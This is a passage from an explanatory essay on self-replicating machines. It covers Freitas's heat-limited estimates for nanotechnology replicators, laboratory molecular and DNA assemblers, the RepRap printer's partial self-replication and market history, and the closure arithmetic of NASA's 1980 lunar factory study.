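Freitas considered heat the most restrictive of these. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. By his figures, an Earth 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it does now. He estimated the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and the waste heat from converting them at 100 million joules per kilogram:

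5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

This led to his best-known result, that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they kept the warming to 4°C. He chose 4°C because it was near the level that climate monitoring would detect at once. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to spot.

The 20-month estimate looks too long. Freitas calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat used in that estimate. Replicators that live on biomass can't release more energy than it contains, so the time falls to about four months. The estimate also depends on wasteful chemistry. If the replicators gave off only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the Earth's water, though Freitas knew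 of no design that efficient. McCluskey (2000), replying on a mailing list, questioned Freitas's assumption that all the heat would be released in a way that held the replicators back.

The analysis is more convincing on accidents. A replicator that could digest every kind of living thing would be very hard to design, and Freitas thought it highly unlikely to arise by chance. He thought simpler machines were a greater near-term risk, especially ones that ate a single uniform material such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Roads would help these machines spread. He recommended constant monitoring and defences built with equally advanced nanotechnology.

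Drexler later moved away from free-living assemblers. In his 2003 reply to Smalley, he described a desktop factory with conveyors, computers and positioning devices of different sizes. It could make another factory like itself but would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal Nanotechnology that manufacturing does not need machines that can operate in the wild. They accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible but said nobody could build one with the tools of the time.

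A desktop factory that needs purified chemicals, outside power and an order from its owner can't spread across a field. Phoenix and Drexler's argument therefore rules out the accident Drexler first warned about, because nobody has a commercial reason to build a machine that could cause it. The argument applies much less to someone who wants to build such a machine as a weapon.

### What laboratories have built

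Physicists have been moving single atoms with probe microscopes for decades. Most of the early experiments that the National Research Council reviewed placed metal atoms on smooth metal surfaces. The bonds there are so weak that the structures last only at very low temperatures. In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction.

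Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois developed a sturdier method in the 1990s. They covered a silicon wafer with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and used a current from the microscope's tip to knock off chosen atoms. The pattern survives at room temperature, and other chemicals react only where the hydrogen is missing. By 2004, researchers connected with an Australian quantum computing project had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

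These results support Drexler on the narrow point that a tip can control where a reaction happens. But in the silicon work, the tip only removes hydrogen, and ordinary chemistry does the rest, including preparing the flat surface and the sharp tip. The committee estimated that if the smallest features in chip manufacturing kept halving every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. It would then be able to make flat patterns at that scale, but the machines would still fill a room.

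Chemists have made more progress with machines that work in solution. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. The machine takes hours to form each bond, while a bacterial ribosome adds many amino acids a second. The ring also uses up the amino acids on its track, so each machine works only once.

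DNA has come closest to replication, because matching strands bind to each other without an arm to position them. At New York University, a group led by Paul Chaikin and Nadrian Seeman folded DNA into flat tiles called rafts, and reported in 2017 that joined rafts could serve as a pattern for more. Loose rafts attach to the parent in the right order, ultraviolet light bonds them to each other, and warming separates the copy from the parent. After 24 cycles the group had more than 7 million copies. The process resembles that of Penrose's blocks, but uses heat and light instead of shaking by hand. In both, the experimenters supply every part ready-made.

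In 2023 members of the same group described a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across. It grips two parts, folds to align them, holds them while ultraviolet light welds them together, and then releases them. It can also assemble copies of its own structure. The robot carries no program, and the experimenters control it by changing the temperature and light for the whole test tube, much as Merkle proposed to do with pressure.

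## How much of itself can a RepRap printer make?

The RepRap (short for "replicating rapid-prototyper") is a 3D printer that makes many of its own parts out of plastic. People buy the rest and assemble the machine. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer, published the idea online in February 2004, and volunteers in several countries helped him develop it.

### Why people do the assembly

In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, a keynote address to an engineering conference, Bowyer (2006) blamed much of the difficulty of self-replication on having one machine both make and assemble its parts. A virus avoids half of this work by leaving construction to the cell it infects. Bowyer proposed a machine that would leave assembly to its owner.

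This divides the work sensibly, because people are dexterous but can't make identical parts all day. Jones and colleagues point out that machines make objects accurately and without tiring, but are bad at manipulating them in ways that a small child finds easy.

The owner also needs a reason to help the printer reproduce. The RepRap team considered machines that would eat pests or live on waste, but preferred one that would reward people for their help, as a flower rewards bees with nectar for pollinating it. A machine versatile enough to print its own parts could probably also print goods for its owner, such as coat hooks, combs and sandals.

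The comparison with bees and flowers explains why someone would want a RepRap better than why they would copy it. A bee usually picks up pollen while it feeds, so it helps the flower reproduce without extra effort. A printer's owner, however, can make any number of coat hooks without ever printing parts for a second machine.

### Why melted plastic

Bowyer chose 3D printing over machining partly because a cutting tool pushes hard against the metal. A milling machine therefore needs a massive base, which a self-copying one would also have to make. Its software must also plan a cutter path that avoids collisions. A 3D printer exerts almost no force, and its software only has to slice a model into flat layers and fill in each one.

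Bowyer then ruled out any printing process that depended on a part the machine probably could not make. Lasers were too expensive and too complicated. Inkjet heads have microscopic features, and their manufacturers sell printers cheaply to profit from the heads, sometimes adding chips that prevent refilling. That left two existing methods, building objects from cut sheets of paper or from melted plastic filament. He chose filament because one machine might eventually print several materials, and so make more of its own parts.

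The process works as follows:

1. A motor grips a plastic filament 3 millimetres thick and pushes it through an insulating tube into a heated brass barrel.
2. The plastic melts and comes out of a nozzle half a millimetre wide.
3. Other motors move the nozzle to draw the outline of one layer and fill it in.
4. The bed drops slightly, and the nozzle draws the next layer, which welds itself to the one below.

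A small fault can ruin the whole part. If a strand is missing, the strand above has nothing to stick to, so it curls up and welds to the wrong place, and the errors accumulate. Sells (2009) calls this "printing on air" in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, a doctoral thesis on the printer's mechanical design.

The team also had trouble finding a suitable plastic. The first melted at about 60°C, which made it easy to work with, but it was stringy and too flexible. The second, ABS, shrank as it cooled, so large parts curled away from the bed. Commercial printers prevent this by printing inside an oven at about 70°C. The team got the same result with a roasting bag and a hair dryer, but the bag kept getting tangled in the machine.

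Vik Olliver, a team member in New Zealand, was testing polylactic acid, or PLA, for environmental reasons, because it comes from plants. He found that it hardly warped. An owner with a small starch crop could also, in principle, grow the printer's raw material. The hard step is drying the lactic acid to less than one part water in 10 million, which the team did by heating it and passing dry nitrogen over it.

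### Why the design is free

Bowyer thought no company could make money from a machine that copies itself, because it would sell only one. If he sold one for €1,000, the buyer could make copies and sell them for €900, the next buyers could charge €800, and so on until the price fell to the cost of materials. He therefore relied on government grants and donations, and released the design under the General Public Licence, a software licence that lets anyone copy and change the work. People who distribute improved versions must do so on the same terms.

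In a February 2011 message reproduced on the RepRap wiki, Bowyer said he approved of open source but had not chosen it on moral grounds. He argued that a replicator with public plans would always outnumber one with secret plans. He didn't pursue companies that closed off the design, because he thought they had made their machines "sterile". He was also sure that printers that could copy themselves would outnumber those that had to come from a conventional factory.

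Bowyer's confidence came from the arithmetic of doubling. In the 2006 address he compared RepRap with a moulding machine that makes 10,000 combs an hour, or 240,000 a day. If each RepRap makes one comb and one copy of itself a day, a single printer becomes 2¹⁸, or 262,144, printers after 18 days, and together they make more combs a day than the moulding machine. He added that the printers would soon run short of resources, and that the example assumed "people give them house-room".

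### The first copy

The team's first production model, Darwin, was an open frame about half a metre on each side, made of threaded steel rods and plastic brackets, with a fibreboard bed. It used about 60 watts and could run off a car battery. A commercial printer made the original Darwin's plastic parts in 2007.

Darwin then took about 100 hours to print the plastic parts for a second machine, which Olliver assembled in about 20 hours. The total cost was roughly £300. At 14:00 UTC on 29 May 2008, at the University of Bath, the new printer finished its first part, a belt tensioner that took 20 minutes to print. The tensioner was the only printed part in the new machine that Darwin had not made.

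Jones and colleagues report that the copy worked as well as the original. Errors need not build up over generations, because every machine prints from the same computer files and its owner adjusts it after measuring with callipers. The accuracy therefore comes partly from the callipers, which RepRap also can't make.

The demonstration stopped short of NASA's Fertility Test, in which the duplicate must produce another complete machine. Owners later began printing full sets of parts for one another. Wade Bortz, a Canadian, was the first to sell a complete set printed on one RepRap. The buyers, two builders in Toronto, paid him with a case of beer.

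### What the percentages count

Sells measured Darwin's closure by counting parts. Darwin printed only 13% of them. Nuts, bolts, washers and other fasteners made up 73%, and other bought parts made up the remaining 14%. If the fasteners are left out, the printed share is:

13 ÷ (13 + 14) = 48%

Sells thought this figure was fairer because each joint needed at least eight fastener parts, mostly so that researchers could take the machine apart, and a finished product could use glue instead. That is reasonable, but somebody would have to buy the glue, and a glued printer would be harder to repair.

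He also counted each motor or complete circuit board as a single part, which makes the printed share look larger. If a printer had 100 parts, of which 48 were printed and five were circuit boards with 40 components each, counting the components separately would cut the printed share from 48% to about 16%.

Darwin also does much worse by weight. It weighs 14 kilograms and contains about 1,200 millilitres of printed parts. PLA weighs about 1.25 grams per millilitre, so even if the parts were solid, they would weigh only 1.5 kilograms, about a tenth of the machine's weight.

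Other sources give much higher shares. RepRap's *About* page claims 70% for "the latest RepRap", leaving out nuts and bolts. Sells's thesis also forecasts shares of 67% and 94%. Reaching 67% would require redesigning Darwin with glued joints and printing simple items such as its bed, springs and gears. Reaching 94% would also require three new print heads, for hard resin, flexible polymer and metal alloy. The most fully printed design in the table is Snappy 3, a later machine that snaps together. RepRap's *Snappy 3* page gives two figures, depending on whether the count includes the chains that guide its cables.

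| Share | Machine | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Darwin | All parts, including fasteners |
| 48% | Darwin and its successor, Mendel | No fasteners |
| 57% | Mendel with simpler bearings | No fasteners |
| 67% | Redesigned Darwin, never built | Glue in place of fasteners |
| 70% | "Latest RepRap" | No nuts or bolts |
| 79% or 85% | Snappy 3 | Parts without or with cable chains |
| 94% | Darwin with three more print heads, never built | Glue in place of fasteners |

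The two Snappy figures show how easily the count can change. Including the cable chains, which consist of many small printed links, raises the printed share by six points, but the builder still has to buy the same parts.

### How fast the printers multiplied

Jones and colleagues give a printing rate of 19 millilitres an hour for a typical part, which includes some air gaps. At that rate, Darwin's plastic parts should take:

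1,200 ÷ 19 ≈ 63 hours

The first copy took longer, and Sells put the whole cycle, including assembly, at about a week.

There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 machines. That is about ten doublings in 30 months:

log₂(4,500 ÷ 4) ≈ 10.1

30 months ÷ 10.1 ≈ 3 months

If every printer had made one copy a week, four machines would have become 4,500 in about ten weeks.

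The three-month figure isn't a replication rate either, because many of the machines did not come from RepRaps. The total includes RepStraps, printers built by other means, often from laser-cut sheets, which could then print parts for a RepRap. Jones and colleagues couldn't tell how many of each there were. They knew that suppliers had sold about 3,000 electronics kits, and they estimated a higher total because some people made their own.

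An earlier estimate makes it even less likely that replication drove the growth. By January 2009 Sells thought there were already more than 1,000 Darwins, largely because a company was selling kits, and he said that exponential growth through replication had "yet to happen". Growing from four machines to 1,000 in a year means doubling about every six weeks, but growth from 1,000 to 4,500 over the next 18 months means doubling only about every eight months. On these rough numbers, the population grew fastest when hardly any of the machines were copies, and its growth slowed once owners could copy them. Sells counted only Darwins, so if many other models already existed, the later growth was even slower.

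### From kits to factories

Two early companies, Bits From Bytes in Britain and MakerBot in the United States, sold laser-cut printers that could make RepRap parts. Both at first shared their designs, as the licence required. In 2012 MakerBot did not share the design of its new Replicator 2. Stratasys, whose founder had patented the filament process, bought MakerBot the following year.

*The Most Self Replicating RepRap Yet* (2015), an article on the hardware hobbyist site Hackaday, said that self-replication stopped being the goal around 2011, as money came into the field. A later Hackaday article, written about ten years after Bowyer's address, called the idea of replication a failure. The writer had built RepRaps and admired the project, but thought that almost no owners were printing more printers.

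According to the article, a set of printed parts cost about $120 when Josef Prusa's simplified version of Mendel became popular. Two years later it cost $40 to $60, and by the time of the article imported sets cost $10 to $20. Bowyer had predicted that prices would fall to nearly the cost of materials, but he had not concluded that owners would then have little reason to spend hours printing parts for strangers. Owners could benefit from their printers without helping them reproduce, and they preferred to repair them, improve them or print the things they had bought them for.

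This is an informed opinion, since the author knew of no good survey. Several readers disagreed, including one who had printed parts for about a dozen printers. But that reader said falling prices had since made printing such parts uneconomic.

Builders also began to use more bought parts. The threaded rods in Darwin's frame were cheap and easy to find, but hard to align. Later designs used sheets of cut metal or plastic, or aluminium bars, which were stiffer and saved hours of adjustment. The Hackaday article compared these supplies to a nutrient-rich environment, where an organism doesn't need to make everything itself.

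Prusa Research, in Prague, comes closer to Bowyer's original idea. It has used hundreds of its own printers to make plastic parts for new ones. The company has a reason to copy its printers, because it sells the copies. But this is still assisted replication, since the company relies on paid staff and buys the motors and electronics.

Most cheap printers now come from Chinese factories. *China Exported 2.46 Million 3D Printers in Four Months* reports that Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 90% of the world's entry-level printers (those costing up to $2,500) in 2025, and that exports in January to April 2026 were 44.7% higher than a year earlier.

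Four Chinese companies, Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic, shipped 88% of entry-level printers in the first quarter of 2026, according to CONTEXT's market analysis *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge*. CONTEXT also found that entry-level machines accounted for 54% of spending on 3D printing systems that quarter. Much of the demand comes from "print farms", businesses that run many printers to make goods for sale. Creality listed its shares in Hong Kong on 29 May 2026, exactly 18 years after the first RepRap copy made its first part.

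A factory-made printer can now cost less than the parts for an early RepRap. The materials for a Mendel cost about €350 in 2010. Bambu Lab's press release *Home 3D Printers are More Accessible Than Ever This Black Friday* (2026) advertises a ready-made printer on sale from €179, or $199 in the United States. The US price is slightly below the $216 that the RepRap wiki gives for building a Snappy 3.

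### Circuits, motors and whole printers

Bowyer never meant the first RepRap to make its own screws, motors or chips. He expected evolution to shorten the list of vitamins later, as users improved the design. Sells went through the list and suggested how a future printer might make or avoid each item:

| Bought part | Why Darwin couldn't print it | Sells's suggestion | His forecast in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
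| Toothed pulleys and gears | The teeth were too fine | Improve print quality | Within a year |
| Drive belts | Its plastic was too stiff | Add a head for flexible polymer | About two years after that |
| Steel rods | Its plastic was too soft and imprecise | Add a resin head, or use hinged linkages | About two years after that |
| Circuit boards | It couldn't print metal | Add an alloy head | About two years after that |
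| Chips and other electronic components | They need a different technology | Adapt research on printed electronics | Much later |
| Motors | They need wire, magnets and a core | Print the wiring in conductive polymer | Much later |
| Heating wire | No printable substitute | None | Much later |

The team made some progress with circuits. Sells printed a plastic part with channels two millimetres wide and filled them from a syringe with Wood's metal, an alloy that melts at 70°C. Air at about 80°C kept the alloy liquid until it reached the channels, where it set into a working pattern of conductors. In the 1940s, the British engineer John Sargrove had used a similar method to make radios, filling grooves in a plastic plate with molten zinc. His grooves also formed some of the components, such as resistors and capacitors.

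The experiment showed that a printer could lay down wiring, but not that it could make a controller. Bowyer planned to plug in the chips by hand. Wood's metal contains lead and cadmium, though a non-toxic alternative exists. It also melts at 70°C, so a circuit made from it has to stay well away from a nozzle that extrudes PLA at 190°C. The RepRap project's page still lists printed circuits as a feature of future versions.

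Motors are even harder to make. Ellery's group needed a commercial laser printer to produce a motor's steel core, which a RepRap that prints only plastic can't make.

Some hobbyists tried to print everything else. The designer of the Snappy printer, who goes by RevarBat on the RepRap wiki, got rid of nearly all the screws, rods and belts and used only one bearing. Snappy 3 measures 480 by 680 by 640 millimetres but can print objects only about 200 millimetres across. It also can't print its own hot nozzle, because a nozzle made of the plastic it uses would melt, as the designer explains in ASME's *Making a Self-Replicating 3D Printer*.

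Another project on the RepRap wiki aimed for a printer with no metal except in its motors, and eventually no stepper motors either. The printer would also have removed finished objects from its own bed, which the owner normally does. In November 2014 the project's author returned to the page after three years away, still interested in the idea but without a finished machine.

### A poor replicator and a successful design

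RepRap achieved assisted replication in 2008, and it went further than robots that snap together finished modules, because it made its brackets from plain plastic filament. But its closure, the share of its own parts that it could make, improved little as the design developed. Mendel weighed half as much as Darwin, cost €150 less and could print objects nearly twice as large by volume, but both printers made 48% of their own parts. As Bowyer had predicted, users selected for better printers, and these often needed more bought parts. Snappy printed more of its own parts, but factory-made machines spread instead.

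Bowyer's 2011 question now has a clear answer, at least for the present market. Conventional factories have proved much better at making printers, and theirs have far outnumbered those that owners copied at home. Jones and colleagues had described all of human engineering, which includes those factories, as one vast replicator that copies itself with people's help. They described RepRap as an attempt to fit as much of that replicator as possible into a machine that one person could carry.

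RepRap has been far more successful as a design for people to copy and modify than as a machine that copies itself. Before RepRap, the cheapest commercial printer of this type cost about €30,000, according to the project. Douglas and Bertasius (2024), in *Can You 3D Print a 3D Printer?*, credit RepRap with starting the growth of low-cost 3D printing and giving rise to many of its companies. Improvements could spread without anyone copying a whole machine. Olliver replaced a toothed belt with the kind of ball chain used on bath plugs, another member redrew the plastic parts for a laser cutter, and a father and son built a working version out of wood. Even Bambu Lab's software descends from Slic3r, a program from the RepRap community.

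RepRap was only one reason printers became cheap. Stratasys's main patent on the filament process, filed in 1989, expired in 2009, which allowed other companies to sell such machines with or without RepRap. But RepRap gave those companies a tested design and a group of people who already knew how to build and use it. One reader of the later Hackaday article suggested that replication had helped to lower prices even though few people did it, because a manufacturer could not charge much more than the cost of building a RepRap. That is plausible for the early years, when a set of printed parts was a real alternative to a commercial machine, but it doesn't explain how a finished printer can cost less than the parts.

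## Why has physical self-replication stayed partial?

RepRap makes about half of its own parts, the assembling robots make none of theirs, and NASA's lunar factory was never built. NASA's team had a method for finding what such a machine can't supply for itself and estimating how much a missing part matters. Its importance depends on how fast the machines are meant to multiply.

### What a replicator must supply

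*Feasibility*, part of the 1980 lunar study, divides closure into matter, energy and information. The factory must obtain every material and make every part, generate enough power in a usable form, and direct its own work. If people on Earth steered the robots by radio, the factory could still have full closure of matter and energy, but it would import information.

The team then asked whether the factory could make every kind of part, enough of each kind, and all of them fast enough. A design can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the lunar factory could extract hydrogen, but 4,000 tons of lunar soil would yield only about 200 kilograms. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix on the factory's chemistry, assigns 95% of this to water, ammonia, acids and other chemicals. That leaves 10 kilograms for losses, the amount of hydrogen in about 90 litres of water. Larger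 losses would stop the factory from completing its copy on time.

Hydrogen now looks less scarce on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues, who proposed starting lunar industry with cruder machines, point to the later discovery of polar ice that also contains carbon and nitrogen. But a factory that needs the ice must be near a pole or have the ice delivered.

A factory that can make all its own parts may still take too long to copy itself. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, the appendix on making parts, assumes that an average part weighs 100 grams, so a 100-ton factory has about a million parts. The casting robot can prepare moulds for about 100 parts at a time. To finish in a year, it must complete a batch every 52 minutes, or roughly one mould every 30 seconds. If each mould took a minute, the factory would need two years to copy itself.

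### How filling one gap opens another

The team's method was to start with a design, list everything it needed, and compare the list with what the factory could make. For each missing item, they would add a machine or process, list what the addition needed, and repeat the comparison until nothing was missing. They would then remove any capacity the factory didn't use. The team admitted that this method was cumbersome.

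The team applied the method most fully to chemicals. The lunar factory needs a little boron to give the silicon in its chips the right electrical properties. The soil it processes in a year could yield at most about four kilograms, which the team considered more than enough. Extracting the boron takes sulphuric acid, and purifying it takes chlorine. The factory gets chlorine by treating another mineral with more sulphuric acid. Making the acid requires sulphur, oxygen, water and a catalyst. The team kept checking each new chemical in this way until the list stopped growing, at 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral and 11 further chemicals.

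The one remaining gap was the hot filament on which boron is deposited in the last step of its purification. The team hadn't investigated what the filament could be made of, but noted that the factory would probably need less than a kilogram of the material. That is under a thousandth of one per cent of the factory's mass, but without a filament or another way to purify boron, the factory could not make its chips as planned.

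The team didn't attempt the same exercise for parts because it estimated that a complete list, down to the screws and washers, would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. It relied instead on a general list of common components, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes. Industry used about 300 processes at the time, but the team argued that four processes could make most of these components: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, drawing out fibres and cutting with lasers.

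This argument is reasonable for bolts and pipes, but it leaves out electronics, which the team treated separately. The study lists the weight of the electronics plant as 3 tons in the main table but 7 tons in the appendix on parts.

The team also gave a condition for the process of filling gaps to end. Suppose that each new kind of part requires, on average, k further kinds that the factory can't yet make. If k stays the same from round to round, a design that starts with N kinds of part will end with:

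N × (1 + k + k² + …) = N ÷ (1 − k)

A factory with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 kinds if k is 0.5, to 10,000 if k is 0.9 and to 100,000 if k is 0.99, and it grows without limit if k is one or more.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, who designed the factory that builds whole factories, argued that the list of machines needed must be finite. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and one machine can usually make several kinds, so a finite set of machines can make them all. That is true, but it would still be true if the smallest self-sufficient set were as large as the whole of world industry. *Feasibility* acknowledges that nobody knew the minimum size, and no later design has established it.

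### Why the last few per cent cost so much

For materials, the team could put numbers on the difficulty. It calculated how much soil the factory must process to get enough of each element:

soil per kilogram of machine = element's share of the machine ÷ (element's share of the soil × fraction recovered)

A machine might be 30% aluminium and 1% copper. Lunar soil from the dark plains is about 6.8% aluminium and 0.00144% copper, and the team assumed that the factory would recover 93% of each. Each kilogram of machine would then require 4.7 kilograms of soil for its aluminium and about 750 for its copper. If the other elements are as plentiful as aluminium, about five kilograms of soil would supply 99% of each kilogram of machine, but the 1% that is copper would require 150 times as much.

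The team found the same pattern in three lists of materials:

| List of materials | Elements | Soil needed for full closure, per kilogram of machine |
|---|---|---|
| Everything US industry used | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Main non-fuel materials people used | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own list | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil was enough for more than 90% closure. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

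A designer can also avoid rare elements, as the team did by leaving copper off its list and using aluminium wire. This helped greatly, but the factory still fell slightly short of full closure, because its chemical plant was meant to process 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine and closure needed 45.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Closure figures for whole machines are harder to compare, because the result depends on what the designer measures. Suppose a 100-kilogram machine consists of:

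- 200 metal castings, weighing 90 kilograms and worth $2 a kilogram
- 10 motors, weighing 9 kilograms and worth $30 a kilogram
- 5 circuit boards with 2,000 components between them, weighing 1 kilogram and worth $1,000

If the machine can make only the castings, its closure is 90% by mass. By number of parts, closure is 93% if each circuit board counts as one part, but only 9% if every component on the boards counts separately. By value, it is 12%, because the castings are worth $180 of the $1,450 total.

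Mass is the useful measure if the main cost is launching a rocket, and value is better for a factory that buys its parts on Earth. Neither measure is enough to determine whether the machine can replicate, because it stops if it lacks even one essential part that costs a dollar.

Real machines have the same uneven mixture. According to *Lunar Demandite*, the computers that handle commands and data typically make up 6–7% of a spacecraft's mass before fuel. A factory could therefore make about 93% of that mass without making a computer. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimate that a small space probe using current and near-term technology could copy 70% of its own mass. The first probe would carry the microchips and other microelectronics for its copies.

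Some claims of full closure also depend on a stock of imports. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes robots that would build tools from asteroid rock using 18th- and 19th-century methods. It claims 100% closure until the vitamins from the original probe run out. By the usual definition, this is partial closure, because the robots rely on supplies they cannot make.

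### What 4% of imports does to growth

A small import share matters little for one copy and a great deal for a thousand. If a 100-ton factory makes 96% of its own mass, each copy needs 4 tons of imports. After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, of which 1,023 are copies:

1,023 × 4 tons = 4,092 tons

The imports weigh 41 times as much as the original factory, and half of them are for the last doubling, so they arrive faster and faster.

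Now suppose that Earth can send only 40 tons a year, enough for ten copies, and that the factories could otherwise double every year. Doubling takes 4 tons of imports in the first year, then 8, 16 and 32, so there are 16 factories after four years. Doubling again in the fifth year would take 64 tons, so from then on they can add only ten factories a year. After ten years there are 76 factories instead of 1,024. Saving the unused imports from the early years would help a little, but the ten-year total of 400 tons can supply at most 100 copies.

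When the supply of material is fixed, the number of self-replicating factories grows linearly and eventually stops growing. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, wrote in 1984 that a robot factory would grow exponentially if its machines reproduced faster than they wore out. But if each new factory needs 4 tons of supplied material, and there is only enough for ten factories a year, the total can rise by at most ten a year. If each factory lasts 20 years, growth stops at 200, because all ten new factories are then needed to replace old ones.

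The table shows how the result changes with closure:

| Share of mass made locally | Imports per 100-ton copy | Imports for ten doublings | Copies a year from 40 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 tons | 30,690 tons | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons | 4 |
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons | 10 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons | 40 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | 102 tons | 400 |

Cutting the import share by a factor of ten allows only a little over three more doublings from the same total supply of imports. Partial closure is still valuable. At 96% closure, each imported ton yields 25 tons of factory, which may be all the replication some lunar projects need.

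But it greatly weakens the case for very cheap machines. Ellery's launch cost of $2 per kilogram for a million copies assumes full closure. If 4% of each copy's mass came from Earth at his launch price of $2 million per kilogram, that share alone would cost $80,000 per kilogram of machinery, however many copies the factory made.

Metzger and colleagues designed their programme around this problem. They say that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, which requires heavy equipment to make chips. But within a few decades of exponential growth, the industry would need so many chips that even these tiny parts would become too expensive to launch. Their lunar industry therefore begins by importing complete machines, then boxes of electronics, then only chips. In the fourth of its six main generations, it builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and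 in the fifth it makes its own chips.

### Are chips the main obstacle?

Designers of very different replicators agree that chips are hard to make. O'Neill, Borgue and Hein, and Chirikjian would all import chips or the computers that contain them, and NASA's team assigned them to a separate plant that it barely described. Ellery ruled out a chip factory as too expensive and complex, and such a factory would also need suppliers of chemicals and equipment. The chain of suppliers is long because chips need very small amounts of very pure materials, such as the boron in the lunar study, and each purification step requires other materials that don't end up in the chip.

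A replicator that used older electronics instead of chips would not need a chip factory, but Ellery notes that it would have to give up present-day computers, their software and high-efficiency solar cells. With less efficient cells, it would need a larger solar array and so have more to copy. A factory run by relays or vacuum tubes would also need some other way to recognise boulders and broken parts.

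Still, chips can't explain most of the shortfall. If they were the only serious obstacle, somebody should have built a machine that makes everything except its chips, and nobody has come close. RepRap builders also buy motors, rods, bearings and heating wire, all of which existed long before the microchip. Chips are a good explanation for why a very advanced replicator would stop at 96% or 99%, but the physical machines have stopped much earlier.

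### More processes, more machines

A more general difficulty is that a machine needs more equipment to make more of its parts. Chirikjian describes a trade-off for designers, in which a more complex system can work from simpler inputs, even raw materials, but has more to reproduce.

Students at the University of Bristol tested one version of this trade-off between 2014 and 2016. Three successive groups, each of three or four people with a budget of £600, tried to combine a RepRap with a milling machine. Goudswaard, Hicks and colleagues (2017), in *Realisation of Self-Replicating Production Resources Through Tight Coupling of Manufacturing Technologies*, compare the results:

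| Machine | Share of parts it could make, without fasteners | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley and Mendel, the original RepRaps | 38% | Print plastic |
| Holliger, 2014 | 54% | Mill foam test pieces, with some cuts in fibreboard |
| Galen, 2015 | 50% | Print, and mill fibreboard after a manual tool change |
| Bertha, 2016 | 73% | Print and mill, changing tools automatically |

The 38% for Mendel is ten points lower than the RepRap team's own figure, which also leaves out fasteners, so the gain from Mendel to Bertha matters more than the exact percentages. Much of that gain came from Bertha's frame, which was made of milled fibreboard with printed joints. Because milling puts much more force on a machine than printing does, the frame had to be nearly five times as stiff as the original. The students left the price of the milling tool out of Bertha's £394.

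Goudswaard and colleagues concluded that adding a function to a machine raises its self-replicability by letting it make more of its own parts, but lowers it by making the machine more complicated. For the same reason, they doubted that printing electronics would necessarily help. At Bristol the gain exceeded the loss, at least by number of parts, which suggests that RepRap had not reached a fixed limit and that adding the right process can still raise self-replicability. But the milling machine helped with the frame, which was already one of the easier parts to make. To make the motor in its own milling tool, Bertha would need to wind wire and shape magnetic metal, and each job needs more equipment.

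### Precision and measurement

A self-replicating machine must make parts at least as accurate as its own, or later generations will stop working. The lunar factory's plaster moulds would be accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre for small parts, but an error of two hundredths of a millimetre per centimetre would add up to two millimetres in a part a metre long. The team expected about a tenth of the parts to need finishing with a laser.

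The laser would then have to help make another laser, whose mirrors are among its most precise parts. An engineer advising the team argued that a laser can smooth a rough mirror accurately enough for use in another laser. If he was right, a tool can make something more accurate than the material it starts with, and precision need not decline with each copy. But the team said it could not yet satisfactorily explain how to make and assemble the laser's other parts.

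Errors can also accumulate through the patterns used for copying. Chirikjian gives the example of a mould that makes a casting, which is then used to make the next mould. Each round adds random flaws. If these are independent and typically 0.1 millimetres in size, the total error grows with the square root of the number of rounds, typically reaching 0.5 millimetres after 25. He suggests using symmetry as a check. If a part should be the same on both sides, the machine can look for differences between them and correct the error.

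NASA's casting robot makes its moulds by pressing about a thousand sample parts into plaster, and every new factory needs its own set of samples. If the robot casts the new samples from the old ones, any flaws pass from factory to factory. It could avoid this by carving the new samples to stored measurements, as RepRap prints each generation's parts from the same computer files. But the carving tools would then need calibrating, and the factory would have to copy its measuring instruments too.

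Chirikjian expects that accumulated errors would almost always make later generations work less well, whatever correction the designer adds. He thinks replicators could still be useful, since a machine that multiplied the original effort 10 to 100 times before failing would still be "tremendous". The need for precision seems to limit how many generations can run unattended, and it adds instruments to the list of parts, but it doesn't explain why so few machines have made even one complete set of parts.

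### Hands and control software

People have done much of the assembly so far, partly because robots have trouble with loose and disordered parts. Symmetrical parts can make the job easier. Chirikjian notes that a plain cube fits into a square hole in any of 24 orientations, while a part with no symmetry fits in only one. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) names jamming as one of the biggest problems for its theoretical replicator, which is modelled on living cells. Its machines work in computer simulations under 14 simplifying rules, but nobody has built them.

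Factories usually remove disorder by delivering each part to a known place, as the Johns Hopkins team did for its robot. By 1980 this worked well enough for the Japanese company Fanuc to announce a plant where robots would make other robots. The plant was to produce about $70 million of machinery in its first year, but it would still have 100 supervisory staff and would not make all the components of its own machines.

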